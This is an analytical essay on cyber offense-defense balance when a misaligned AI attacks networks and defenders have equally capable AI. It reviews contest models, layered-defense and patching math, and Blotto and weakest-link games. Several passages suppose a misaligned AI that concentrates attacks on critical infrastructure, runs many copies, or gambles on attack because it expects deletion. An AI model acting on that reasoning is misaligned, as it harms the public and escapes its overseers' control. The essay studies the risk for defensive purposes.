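# Attack surface and the burden of coverage: can AI-equipped defenders match a fast, misaligned AI?

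## The argument that defenders must cover everything

An attacker can choose one point to strike in a computer network, a city or a country. The defenders do not know which one, so they have to guard them all. Security specialists have long considered this an advantage for attackers. Writers on AI risk apply the same reasoning to a *misaligned AI*, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Their worst case is *AI takeover*, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot reverse.

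A common reply is that people will have AI systems of their own. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, links the AI researcher Yann LeCun to the hope that "good AI" will stop "bad AI". But Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that even powerful, well-intentioned AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems with roughly human breadth) would often fail to stop hostile ones, because attack can be easier than defense, people would not trust the good systems enough, and resources would run short.

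The disagreement is most interesting when both sides have equally fast and capable AI, and some people in the industry expect roughly that. According to Axios, Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, expects AI agents on both offense and defense within five years, with few humans involved on either side.

### A town with three targets

Take a town with a hospital, a water utility and a bank. The bank pays a security team that works round the clock. The hospital runs old servers. The utility has two technicians, who control its pumps over the internet. All the points at which someone could enter or disrupt these systems, from the bank's login page to the pump controls, make up the town's *attack surface*. The argument for the attacker then runs as follows:

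1. The attacker needs only some sufficient set of successes. A criminal who wants a ransom needs one institution.
2. The attacker chooses the time, place and form of the first move. This freedom is its *initiative*.
3. The attacker can put most of its force on a few points while the defenders' force is spread over many. This is *concentration*.
4. The defenders cannot tell which point comes next, so they pay to protect every point an attacker might choose, including those that nobody ever attacks. This cost is the *coverage burden*.
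5. Equal tools therefore need not give equal results.

Suppose an attacker runs 300 AI agents, and a water utility, a bank and a hospital run 100 each, so the totals match. If the attacker sends all 300 against the water utility, it outnumbers the defenders there by three to one. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) recalls an old rule of thumb that an invader in land warfare needs this ratio. The bank and the hospital could lend the utility their agents within seconds, but only if all three institutions had agreed beforehand.

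*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) observes that, in research on attacking and defending AI models, a claim of defense is implicitly universal and a claim of attack only existential, since a defense has to hold everywhere and an attack only has to work somewhere. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) adds that defenders must succeed continuously, and argues that AI agents often amplify the asymmetry. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that deploys AI. If the firm's attack surface grows in proportion to its deployment, the firm can keep up by scaling its defense at the same rate. If the surface grows faster, even the best level of defense no longer fully offsets the growth. The paper interprets this faster growth as reflecting an attacker who can concentrate effort while the defender cannot, but the model assumes that asymmetry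 rather than deriving it.

Suppose one of the hospital's servers has a *vulnerability*, a flaw that someone can abuse. A working way to abuse it is an *exploit*, and the change that removes it is a *patch*. A flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about, and so haven't patched, is a *zero-day*. AI has made zero-days easier to find. According to Nguyen's *Scaling Intelligence*, the AI company Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that its Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

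The hospital is a *trailing-edge organization*, one that adopts security tools late and runs old systems, as many small hospitals and water utilities do. The utility is a *chokepoint* because the hospital and much else in town stop working without water. All three institutions form a small *monoculture* because they use the same remote-access program, and one flaw in it would expose them all to attack. A contractor services the pumps through its own connection, and neither the contractor nor the utility thinks it is responsible for watching that connection. A boundary that divides responsibility or information in this way is a *seam*.

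The bank has *defense in depth*, which means an attacker must get past every one of several layers of protection. The town can afford only one inspector for the three institutions, so it chooses at random which one the inspector visits. A *security game* models this situation. A defender commits to a randomized schedule, and an attacker who knows the probabilities picks a target.

The *offense-defense balance* is how much an attacker must invest, relative to a defender, to reach a given chance of success. In some areas of computing, it appears to favor attackers heavily. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research on attackers who hide new flaws inside bug fixes offered to overworked software maintainers. In that research, the attack costs about a thousandth as much as the defense, and automated defenses catch only around 62 percent of attempts. Lohn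 lists other meanings of the term, including damage done, leverage over a rival and inconvenience, and doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable.

### What equal speed cancels

People often say that a misaligned AI would win because of its speed. Speed here refers to at least three advantages, and speeding up the defenders too would affect each one differently.

Reaction time is the easy part for defenders to match. An AI that crosses the hospital's network in seconds will beat a technician who is asleep at home, but it has no such edge over a defensive AI that notices and responds in seconds. In a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Caleb Withers notes that human timelines often hold back cyber operations. AI can remove that limit for attackers and defenders alike.

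The attacker still has the advantage of moving first. However fast the hospital's AI is, it responds to an attack that has already begun, at a time the attacker chose and perhaps through a zero-day the attacker found months earlier. Matching the attacker's speed shortens the delay before the response. That may be enough when the harm builds up slowly, as in the theft of a large archive, but it helps little when the first move itself does the harm.

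Covering systems with different owners also remains a burden, and of the three it seems the hardest to speed up. The bank's AI might write a patch for the utility's pumps in a minute, but it has no right to install it. The utility has to test the change, perhaps stop the pumps, and answer to the town if the water fails. Lohn points out that state, local, tribal and territorial governments largely manage critical infrastructure in the United States, and that installing patches has historically taken much longer than writing them. He expects AI to help more with testing updates than with producing them, so the burden could shrink, but the people who approve a change still work at human speed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the *International AI Safety Report* that without standard quality checks for AI tools, defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt them, a constraint attackers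 don't face.

The law also slows defenders. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that a defensive AI which follows its owners' wishes would have to stay within the law, because its owners are liable for it. If an attacker operates from a server in a neighboring town, a hospital's AI could not legally break in to switch it off. Thiessen goes further in *Michael Thiessen's Shortform*, an informal comment on the forum LessWrong, arguing that an AI could not truly defend one home just by waiting for attacks, since an enemy might cut off the power. It would have to monitor and control a part of the world far larger than the home.

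### Nine arguments on each side

The arguments so far have mostly favored the attacker. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviewed the literature on cyber conflict and found as many existing arguments for the defense as for the offense. He then asked how AI might strengthen or weaken each one.

| Said to favor attackers | Said to favor defenders |
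|---|---|
| One successful campaign is enough | Intruders must get past every layer |
| They choose the victim | They lay out the digital terrain |
| They choose the hour | They can watch their own networks |
| They choose the goal | They can run large AI systems on the spot |
| Targets are easy to find | They outnumber attackers |
| Defenders must keep services running | Attacks take time to prepare |
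| Defenders have more bureaucracy | They can build in backups and manual controls |
| The same weakness recurs in many systems | Attackers risk escalation |
| Many systems rest on a few components | Attack is illegitimate |

The first argument for attackers is that they can try repeatedly and lose little with each failure. Lohn imagines a strong defensive AI that finds and closes off a million attack techniques, and a weaker offensive AI that finds a thousand. If even one of the thousand is missing from the million, the weaker system has a way in. The defender's coverage therefore has to be nearly complete. If each of the thousand independently had a 99.9 percent chance of being on the defender's list, there would be only about a 37 percent chance that all of them were on it. But this assumes that the two systems draw their techniques at random from one large pool. Lohn also gives the case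 in which the stronger system finds everything the weaker one finds, which leaves the attacker with no way in. Two copies of the same AI model might well find the same flaws, which would favor whichever side looked first.

Attackers can choose whom to attack and when. They can pick the hospital with the worst defenses, wait for a cold week to hit the power grid, or strike on the day someone publishes a new vulnerability. They have less freedom when they need something specific. A saboteur who must open the doors of one building on one night has little choice left. Lohn also thinks extra speed may help defenders more here, because attackers already move fast and defenders have been slow to roll out fixes.

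But an intruder must get past every layer of defense. In the bank, it has to reach a machine without tripping the firewall, install software without alerting the antivirus program, and send data out without looking unusual. One mistake can end the attack. There are exceptions, such as the Heartbleed flaw, which let attackers read other users' private information in a single step. Defenders can also slow an intruder down by locking accounts after wrong passwords or requiring a person to approve any disk encryption.

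AI challenges this defensive argument more than any other. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that layered defense has always assumed that attackers lack the resources to push through every layer at every target, and that AI agents let attackers persist with few resources. Lohn sounds more worried in a later op-ed, *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), which warns that defense in depth is breaking down against adaptive, large-scale attackers. However, mass attacks on a given target today typically all fail or all succeed, according to CSET, so a thousand copies of one attack are little more effective than one.

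Defenders control the terrain, so they decide how much there is to cover. The utility can take its pumps off the internet and keep a hand-operated valve. Software makers can prove mathematically that certain programs are secure. Lohn notes that even a superintelligent AI could not break such a program directly and would have to attack the assumptions behind the proof, such as those about the hardware. If expert-level AI became widely available, small organizations could configure their systems as well as large firms do. They might even become harder targets, since they have less surface to defend.

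Defenders can also log and scan nearly everything on their own networks, with no need for stealth. They can give their AI as much computing power as they can afford, while an intruder must either run a small model on the victim's machine or risk discovery by connecting to a larger one elsewhere. Assuming "equal capability" may therefore overstate the attacker's strength inside the bank's network. But monitoring helps only to the extent that defenders examine what it collects. Rob Joyce, when he led offensive hacking at the US National Security Agency, said his teams took the time to know a network better than the people who built and secured it.

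Defenders far outnumber attackers, because nearly everyone has systems to defend. When a bank detects a new attack technique, it can automatically send the details to hospitals and utilities, whereas attackers who share their methods risk alerting defenders.

### Many plans, long plans

It is true both that attackers need only one success and that they must pass every layer. Call a plan any set of steps that would together give the attacker what it wants. The attacker wins if every step of any one plan works, so the defenders must make at least one step fail in every plan. Having many plans to choose from therefore helps the attacker, while the length of each plan helps the defenders. There are many short plans for holding the hospital to ransom. Lasting control over a country would presumably take a long plan with steps well outside computing, though some writers hold that victory in one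 domain would suffice.

The one-success argument also assumes that failed attacks have little consequence for the attacker. A misaligned AI that fails in public might be shut down and have its copies hunted down, risks that a ransomware gang does not face. But *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* notes that a system expecting deletion anyway has reason to bet on a small chance of success, so fear of escalation would hardly restrain it.

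Lohn concludes that AI will strengthen some of the eighteen arguments, weaken others and leave some unchanged, so no single answer covers the whole cyber domain. He calls his assessments preliminary, and they address only how AI shifts the present balance, not who would win. CNAS finds that AI has so far helped defenders but that more autonomous systems could give attackers the advantage. Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), say that the balance has long favored attackers. They also describe, as speculation, a future in which networks find and repair their own flaws. Bengio and colleagues regard the matter as uncertain.

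More argument of this kind is unlikely to settle the question. Researchers can use mathematical models to work out what follows when both sides grow, or when a defender has too few guards for its targets. Airports and ports have tried randomized patrols. Researchers can also set AI attackers against AI defenders on a test network, and collect field data on how many hospitals and utilities have such defenses at all, whether warnings travel between them, and whether safer software leaves less to protect. Case reports cover failures of shared software, attacks that crossed institutional boundaries, and recoveries. Military history includes surprise attacks on several fronts. Only takeover scenarios and government exercises deal with anything like an AI takeover attempt, and their events are invented because there has been no real attempt to observe.

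## Mathematical models of attack and defense growing together

Researchers have built several simple models of what happens when AI multiplies the capabilities of attackers and defenders by the same amount, such as ten. In most of them, the balance between the two sides shifts, toward attackers in some cases and defenders in others. The models can show which assumptions give one side an advantage, but not whether those assumptions hold for a real hospital or power grid. Most of the numbers in them are only illustrative.

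### Measuring the balance at different scales

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) write A for the attacker's investment and D for the defender's, which could be in dollars, troops or hours of work. A *contest success function*, F(A, D), gives the attacker's average success for any pair of investments. Success might be measured by territory taken, computers disrupted, or just whether the attack succeeds.

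Earlier writers on military strategy often expressed the balance between attack and defense as a single ratio. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, the ratio is three to one. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this assumes $6 million would just beat $2 million, which need not be true. Half a border wall is nearly useless because an attacker can go around it, so doubling the spending to finish it much more than doubles its value.

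They therefore use two measures, both of which can change as D grows:

- *Ratio-for-success* fixes a result and looks for the smallest A that achieves it. The measure is D divided by that A, so a higher value means an easier attack.
- *Success-from-a-ratio* fixes the ratio of spending, for example at one to one, and gives the attacker's expected success at each level of spending.

Models in which success depends on the ratio of attack (A) to defense (D) suit the question of equally capable AI, because one can set A equal to D and see what happens as both grow. Garfinkel and Dafoe deliberately set aside the advantage of moving first as a separate matter. In their models, an attacker can surprise the defender about where it strikes but gains nothing from choosing when.

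### Breaking through a line

Their first model is a ground invasion. An attacker can strike at any of N points along a front and needs B times the defender's force at a point to break through. No more than M units can usefully fight at one point, because crowded troops get in each other's way and are an easy target for artillery. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so its best plan is to spread its force evenly. The attacker's best plan is to send M units to as many points as it can. The force that breaks through at each point is the attacker's force there minus B times the defender's, or zero if that is negative.

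Garfinkel and Dafoe plot a case with ten points, where the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through and can send at most one unit against each. If each side has one unit in total, 0.8 units get through. With two or three units each, 1.2 get through. With four, the figure falls back to 0.8. With five or more, nothing gets through, because the defender has at least half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop one attacking unit.

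When both sides' forces are small, growth in both favors the attacker, because it can mass its force where the defender is thin (*gap exploitation*). Once the defender has enough force everywhere, further growth favors the defender (*defensive saturation*). The whole pattern is called *OD-scaling*, for offensive-then-defensive. A much more detailed model by the military analyst Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, also predicts this pattern.

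The result depends heavily on the crowding limit. If everyone in the town from the previous section gets ten times as many AI agents, the attacker sends 3,000 against the water utility's 1,000, and the ratio is still three to one. Growth helps the utility only if extra attacking agents eventually stop being useful. They may stop being useful early if they are copies of one AI that all try the same tricks, but could stay useful much longer if each tries something new.

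The Normandy landings of 1944 illustrate both parts of the model. The Allies used deception to make Germany spread its troops over many possible landing sites, and landed their own troops so densely that Sword Beach became congested. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that with much larger forces on both sides, Germany could have defended all the plausible sites more easily.

### Finding the same flaws

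In their second model, both sides search a system with N flaws. The attacker gains a zero-day whenever it finds a flaw that the defender has missed. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect A × (N − D)/N zero-days. If both sides increase their effort equally, this number rises until each side finds half the flaws, then falls to zero as each side finds all of them.

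Suppose a hospital system has 20 flaws, and the attacker and defender each independently find each flaw with probability x. The attacker has a zero-day when it finds a flaw that the defender misses, which happens with probability x(1 − x) for any given flaw. The chance that the attacker has at least one zero-day is therefore 1 − (1 − x(1 − x))^20.

| Chance of finding each flaw (x) | Zero-days expected | Chance of at least one |
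|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 99.7% |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 85% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 2% |

When attackers and defenders each find 99 percent of the flaws, defenders are no safer than when each side finds only 1 percent. Nearly all the benefit of growth comes as both sides approach finding every flaw, and in a larger system they must get even closer to that point before defenders benefit. If a system has 2,000 flaws instead of 20 and both sides find 99.9 percent of them, an attacker still has about an 86 percent chance of holding a zero-day.

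*Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that AI is moving the search for vulnerabilities from sparse to dense coverage. It includes a guess that Anthropic's Mythos model, together with earlier models and tools, has found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. At that rate, the 20-flaw hospital would be past the peak of the curve if its attacker were equally good and searched independently, but the attacker would still have a 97 to 99 percent chance of holding a zero-day.

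However, the two sides may not search independently, especially if they use the same AI model, as the post's author notes. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that overlap between the two sides' discoveries favors the defender. Suppose 18 of the 20 flaws are of a kind that both sides always find or miss together. The two sides can then differ on only two flaws, and at x = 0.5 the attacker's chance falls from 99.7 to 44 percent. Attackers can also try to reduce the overlap. Some already look for code that hasn't been covered by *fuzzing*, an older technique in which a program feeds software unusual inputs until it crashes.

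Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated searching for flaws has an ambiguous effect in the short term, but would decisively favor defense in the long term if defenders could find most of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

### Why missiles may be different

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce OD-scaling, though it could also arise without them:

- Full coverage of a point by the defender makes an attack there almost certain to fail.
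- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker probably covers at least one point much better than the defender does.
- The attack as a whole succeeds to some degree if it succeeds at one point, and fails if it fails at all of them.

They doubt that missile defense meets the second condition. Suppose an attacker fires A missiles at a ship, and the ship fires D interceptors, divided evenly among them. If each interceptor hits its missile with probability P, and each surviving missile hits the ship with probability Q, the expected number of hits is Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A). If P is 80 percent and every surviving missile hits, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce an expected two hits, and a thousand against a thousand produce 200. To stop this growth, the ship would need something like a solid wall of interceptors,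 but the interceptors would interfere with and destroy one another long before they were that dense.

Defensive drones might do better because they can hover, coordinate closely and deal with several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe call OD-scaling plausible for drones but far from certain.

The risk in the missile case also applies to cyber defense. If an AI filter stops a fixed share of attacks, ten times as many attacks mean ten times as many successes. But unlike a ship's interceptor, which can be fired only once, a firewall screens every attack that arrives, so another layer of software adds protection against all of them.

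### Layers against many attacks

Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, studies what layers can do if AI makes attacks independent, so that each attempt differs from the others. Let p be the chance that a layer fails, n the number of layers, and N the number of attacks. The chance L of at least one breach is then

L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

The formula includes both the one-success argument and the layers argument from Lohn's earlier review, through the number of attacks (N) and the number of layers (n), and the number of layers has the larger effect. In one of his examples, a defender with ten layers, each of which fails 43 percent of the time, faces five attacks and has a 0.1 percent chance of being breached. Each extra layer lets the defender withstand about 2.3 times as many attacks at the same risk, so going from five attacks to five million takes about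 17 more layers.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) uses a similar structure of alternative paths with several steps each, but concludes that attackers have a structural advantage, because their search is bounded while the defenders' problem grows with every combination of systems. Lohn's result requires each new layer to block every path, so it would be much weaker in a network where some paths bypass the new layers.

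Some defenses only delay intruders. In Lohn's delay model, λ is the rate at which defenders detect an intruder and τ is the time the intruder needs for each layer. The chance of getting past all n layers undetected is e^(−λτn). If AI speeds up both sides equally, λ rises by the same factor by which τ falls, so each attack's chance of success stays the same. But faster attackers can make more attempts in a year. When λτ equals 1, about 20 layers hold against millions of attacks, and a millionfold speed-up on both sides would require about 14 more. A change in relative speed is more serious. If attackers become twice as fast relative to defenders, the defenders need twice as many layers to keep each attack's chance of success the same.

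Lohn's count of attempts seems to contain an error. The average length of an attack depends on the average number of layers an intruder faces before detection. His general formula gives that number as 1/(1 − e^(−λτ)), but his equation for the number of attempts (6a) uses 1/e^(−λτ). At λτ = 1, the correction adds about 70 percent to the number of attempts. One extra layer always makes up for the difference, so the error doesn't affect the conclusion.

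A more important error is in Lohn's model of attackers that learn. Once such an attacker breaks a layer, the layer stays broken for that attacker until the defenders catch the attacker and repair everything. In his example there are 15 layers, each takes 20 attempts on average to break, defenders detect 5 percent of attempts, and 100,000 attackers try. He puts the chance of any breach at under 5 percent, but this assumes every attacker needs the average number of attempts. Some would get lucky and break a layer on the first or second try, and those attackers are the most likely to escape detection. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, an attacker passes a layer undetected about 49 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of the 100,000 gets past all 15 layers is then about 87 percent, and it takes about 21 layers to bring it below 5 percent. Six more layers is a modest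 addition, so Lohn's general point still holds, but a defender who relied on his figure would probably suffer a breach.

Lohn assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, which fits rival criminals better than a single misaligned AI running 100,000 copies of itself. But he also leaves out an advantage for defenders, who might shut out many attackers by repairing a weakness that one attacker revealed.

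### When new flaws keep arriving

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models the open flaws in one piece of software as a queue. New flaws join the queue, and each leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. Defenders have a fixed patching capacity, while attackers exploit more flaws when the queue is longer. The paper compares a world without AI to worlds in which AI makes things happen four times as fast.

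| Per unit of time | New flaws | Patching capacity | Exploits | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 2.06 | 41% |
| AI on both sides | 20 | 10 | 8.24 | 41% |
| AI for attackers only | 20 | 2.5 | 13.23 | 66% |

With AI on both sides, the average queue doesn't get longer and attackers exploit the same share of flaws, but the hospital suffers four times as many successful exploits each year. The paper's introduction says exploits can grow more than proportionally even in this balanced case, but its example doesn't support this. The absolute figures also look too low, because if five flaws arrive and defenders patch at most 2.5, at least 2.5 must end in exploits. Correcting this would raise all three figures without changing their order.

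This result depends heavily on the assumption that AI also makes new flaws arrive four times as fast. In another of the paper's examples, 100 flaws arrive per unit of time. When patching capacity equals arrivals, 6.79 flaws end in exploits, and doubling that capacity reduces the number to 0.29. Defenders would therefore benefit greatly from AI that sped up patching without producing more flaws.

A follow-up paper, *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026), models attackers who attract other attackers, for example when word of a flaw spreads. In this model, the average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if attackers multiply more slowly than defenders discover flaws, and also more slowly than defenders can patch with the capacity left after keeping up with new flaws. Otherwise, a few flaws stay open so long and attract so many attacks that the average is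 infinite. For a fixed total budget, defenders do best when their discovery rate equals their spare patching rate. If attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw, the average stays finite anyway.

Cosandal and colleagues also report that equal AI improvements on both sides can make a safe system unsafe. This can't happen if AI multiplies every rate in the model by the same factor, because comparisons between the rates would not change. At least one rate has to lag, and in their example it is the rate of discovering flaws. "Equal speed" therefore has to mean equal speed at each stage of the defenders' work.

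Their formula assumes that patching delays become exponentially rarer as they get longer. But Yun and colleagues found that long delays were far more common than that in records of 4,410 flaws from open-source projects. If the same is true elsewhere, the formula's average becomes infinite as soon as attackers multiply at all. The real number of attackers is limited, but the slowest patches may still matter much more than the typical one.

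### Weak points in the assumptions

Lohn's formula multiplies the failure chances of the layers, which is correct only if the layers fail independently. Layers that share software sometimes fail together. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a single flaw in the hospital's operating system lets attackers through every layer. A determined attacker would find that flaw, so adding layers could not reduce the risk of a breach much below 1 percent.

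The 20-flaw example assumes a fixed stock of flaws. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) drops that assumption for attacks that make AI systems misbehave. If the number of possible attacks is finite, each has some minimum chance of being found in every round of testing, and repairs work and last, then defenders will eventually cover them all. With a million possible attacks and a 1 percent chance of finding each one per round, about 1,850 rounds give 99 percent confidence of complete coverage. Doubling the number of attacks would add only about 70 rounds, although keeping the chance at 1 percent for each would presumably take more testing per round. If the attack surface grows forever, defenders may eventually cover every attack but always have at least one still uncovered, and an attacker needs only one. The LessWrong post is more hopeful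 about ordinary software, because developers could use AI to find flaws before they release it.

The assumption that most undermines the optimistic results is that finding a flaw is as good as fixing it. If both sides find 99.9 percent of the flaws in the 20-flaw example, but the hospital has installed patches for only 90 percent of those it knows about, the attacker's chance of holding a usable flaw rises from 2 to 88 percent. Publishing a patch can make things worse for those who don't install it, because attackers can study the patch to learn what the flaw was. In a 2026 campaign that Cosandal and colleagues describe, an attacker used hundreds of AI agents against recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut software and first took control of a real system in under four hours.

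*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, an earlier set of models from CSET, found that automated exploit writing helped attackers more than automated patch writing helped defenders, but that installing patches faster could matter more than either. Some systems can't be patched reliably, and *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an essay on Schneier's website, predicts that attackers will concentrate on old software of this kind.

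These models also have a single defender, or treat many defenders as one. In their model of software flaws, Garfinkel and Dafoe count everyone with an interest in patching as "the defender", as if they all shared what they found. In Lohn's model, the layers protect one target. Suppose an attacker can choose among 1,000 institutions, each with ten layers that fail 43 percent of the time, and makes as many attempts against each as it previously made against one. Every institution would need about nine more layers to keep the chance of any breach as low as it was for a single institution. If one institution has only five layers, there is a 77 percent chance that at least one of 100 independent attacks on it gets through, however many layers the others have. When defenders can't install enough layers everywhere, they have to decide which targets to protect less.

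## Models of protecting many targets with limited means

In 1921 the mathematician Émile Borel described a game, now called *Colonel Blotto*, in which two players each spread a fixed number of troops over several battlefields without seeing how the other has spread theirs. Whoever has more troops on a battlefield wins it, and each player tries to win as many as possible. *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) surveys the game and its later variants, which differ mainly in how many battlefields a player has to win and how much luck affects the result on each one. Both differences affect whether an attacker should concentrate troops on a few battlefields.

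### Even odds for a weak attacker

In the town described earlier, each of the three institutions has 100 AI agents. An attacker who knows this and has 300 agents can send 150 to each of two institutions and win both. The defenders do better if they pool their agents and divide them secretly and at random. In the solution to Borel's game, each side sends each institution anywhere from zero to 200 agents, with every number equally likely and the total always 300. The attacker then wins 1.5 institutions on average instead of two.

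Concentration appears when the forces are unequal. Let S be the stronger side's force, W the weaker side's, and n the number of targets (at least three). If W/S is greater than 2/n, the solution is as follows:

- The stronger side sends some force to every target, at a random level between zero and 2S/n.
- The weaker side sends nothing to a given target with probability 1 − W/S. Otherwise it picks a random level from the same range.
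- The weaker side wins nW/(2S) targets on average.

Suppose 6,000 institutions share 6,000 units of defensive force, and a single attacker has 60 units. By striking only about 60 institutions, the attacker gets even odds at each and wins about 30, despite having a hundredth of the defenders' total force. Kovenock and Roberson call this a "guerrilla warfare" strategy.

To shut the attacker out, the defenders would need n times its force, enough to match it at every target at once. That would be 360,000 units, sixty times what they have. Full coverage is more realistic with few targets. *Errata* (Roberson, 2010) corrects the solution for attackers close to this limit. By the corrected formula, if there are ten targets, an attacker with a fifth of the defenders' force wins one on average, an attacker with an eighth wins 0.4, and an attacker with a tenth wins none.

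The outcome here depends only on the ratio of the two forces, so AI that multiplied both by ten would leave the attacker with the same 30 institutions. Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model includes a crowding limit that lets growth in both forces favor the defender, but Borel's game has no such limit.

The model also assumes that the larger force always wins. In a 1958 version by Friedman, which Kovenock and Roberson describe, a side's chance of winning each battle equals its share of the force present. Both sides then spread their force over every target in proportion to its value. The attacker with 60 units wins about 59 of the 6,000 institutions on average, nearly twice as many as before, without concentrating its force.

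Another assumption is that no unit can be in two places at once. That is true of computing power, but not of a patch, which thousands of institutions can install. Kovenock and Roberson solve a case in which only one side can make an *infrastructure investment*, which adds the same force everywhere at once. Suppose each of the 6,000 institutions is worth $100,000 to both sides, and the investment gives each one $10,000 worth of protection at a cost of $1,000 per institution. The defenders then come out $54 million ahead on average and the attacker gains nothing. Without the investment, neither side would gain. But the roles are reversible, so an attacker with an exploit that works everywhere would have the same advantage.

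### When losing one target is enough

In Borel's game, a defender who loses one battlefield still has the others, but some systems fail if any part fails, as when one broken section stops a pipeline from delivering oil. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models conflicts of this kind, in which the defender must hold every front and the attacker needs only one. Game theorists call the defender's objective *weakest-link* and the attacker's *best-shot*. In these models, each side buys as much force as it thinks worthwhile instead of starting with a fixed amount.

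*The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) proves that if the larger force always wins, the attacker in such a system never strikes more than one target. The attacker picks that target at random and might not attack at all.

Suppose a pipeline needs all ten of its pumping stations to run. Keeping it running is worth $20 million to its owner, and stopping it is worth $1 million to an attacker. By Kovenock and Roberson's formulas, the attacker strikes half the time, at one random station, with a random amount of force costing up to $1 million. The owner can protect all ten stations equally, at a random level costing up to $1 million per station. Half of the attacks succeed, so the pipeline fails 25 percent of the time, even though the owner spends an average of $5 million, twenty times the attacker's average of $250,000.

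The attacker targets only one station because a second success would add nothing. If the first attack succeeded, any force used on a second station would be wasted.

The outcome depends on the ratio D/(nA), where D is the value of a successful defense to the owner, A is the value of a successful attack to the attacker, and n is the number of stations. In the example, the ratio is 2. When it is below 1, the attacker always strikes, and the owner sometimes leaves the whole pipeline unguarded. If the pipeline were worth only $5 million to its owner, the owner would leave it unguarded half the time, and it would fail 75 percent of the time.

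If AI made force ten times cheaper for both sides, neither D/(nA) nor the chance of failure would change. Equal AI therefore neither removes nor worsens the disadvantage of having ten stations to protect. If force became ten times cheaper for the attacker alone, the $20 million pipeline would fail 90 percent of the time.

Clark and Konrad let luck play a larger part, using the same lottery rule as Friedman. The attacker's best plan is then to strike every target with equal force, because each strike is another chance to win. The defender still does badly, even when a successful defense is worth ten times as much to the defender as a successful attack is to the attacker. In that case, the defender holds all its targets 75 percent of the time when there are three, but only 39 percent when there are ten. With eleven, it spends as much on defense as it expects to gain. Clark and Konrad find that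 with enough targets this happens even to a defender with an advantage at each one, and that defenders sometimes surrender without any effort.

A number, m, connects the two rules by setting how much an advantage in force matters. If the attacker sends *a* units of force and the defender sends *d*, the attacker wins with probability a^m/(a^m + d^m). When m is 1, this is the lottery, and a side with twice the other's force wins 67 percent of the time. When m is 10, that side wins 99.9 percent of the time, which is nearly the rule that the larger force always wins.

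Concentrating on one random target is therefore the attacker's best plan when one success is enough, using force means giving up something of value, the larger force nearly always wins, and the attacker can't see where the defenses are. The best plan could change if the attacker gave up little by using force. Kovenock and Roberson mention a model by Bernhardt and Polborn in which a "committed" attacker gives up nothing by using its force, so it keeps attacking until it loses or runs out of targets. A misaligned AI that expected to be deleted anyway might behave like this.

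Attackers would also have more reason to attack every target if luck played a larger part in the outcome. CSET observes that mass attacks on one target tend to all succeed or all fail, which suggests that luck currently plays a small part once an attacker has chosen its method. If AI made every attempt different, each repeated attack would be more like a separate chance to succeed.

*The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) tested both rules in a laboratory. According to figures from an earlier version of the study, attackers struck a single random target more than 80 percent of the time when the larger force always won. Under the lottery rule, where their best plan was to attack every target, they did so less than 30 percent of the time and still struck a single target almost 45 percent of the time. People seem to concentrate their attacks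 even when spreading them would work better. An AI that could calculate the best plan might avoid this mistake.

### Any one, fifty at once, or one in particular

An attacker's chances also depend on how many successes it needs. Suppose it tries to breach all 6,000 institutions, and each attempt independently has a 0.1 percent chance of success. It can expect six breaches, but whether that is enough depends on its goal:

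- **Any one institution:** The attacker fails only if all 6,000 attempts fail. Its chance of success is 1 − 0.999^6000, or about 99.8 percent.
- **At least 50 at once:** The chance is less than one in a billion billion billion.
- **One named institution:** The chance is 0.1 percent.

Writers on AI takeover disagree about which of these a takeover would require.

The chance of breaching 50 institutions at once rises very steeply with the attacker's ability. If each attempt had a 0.5 percent chance of success, the attacker would reach 50 only about 0.05 percent of the time. At 1 percent, it would do so 92 percent of the time. A fairly small lead over the defenders could therefore make a mass attack practical, even while any given institution still had a 99 percent chance of avoiding a breach.

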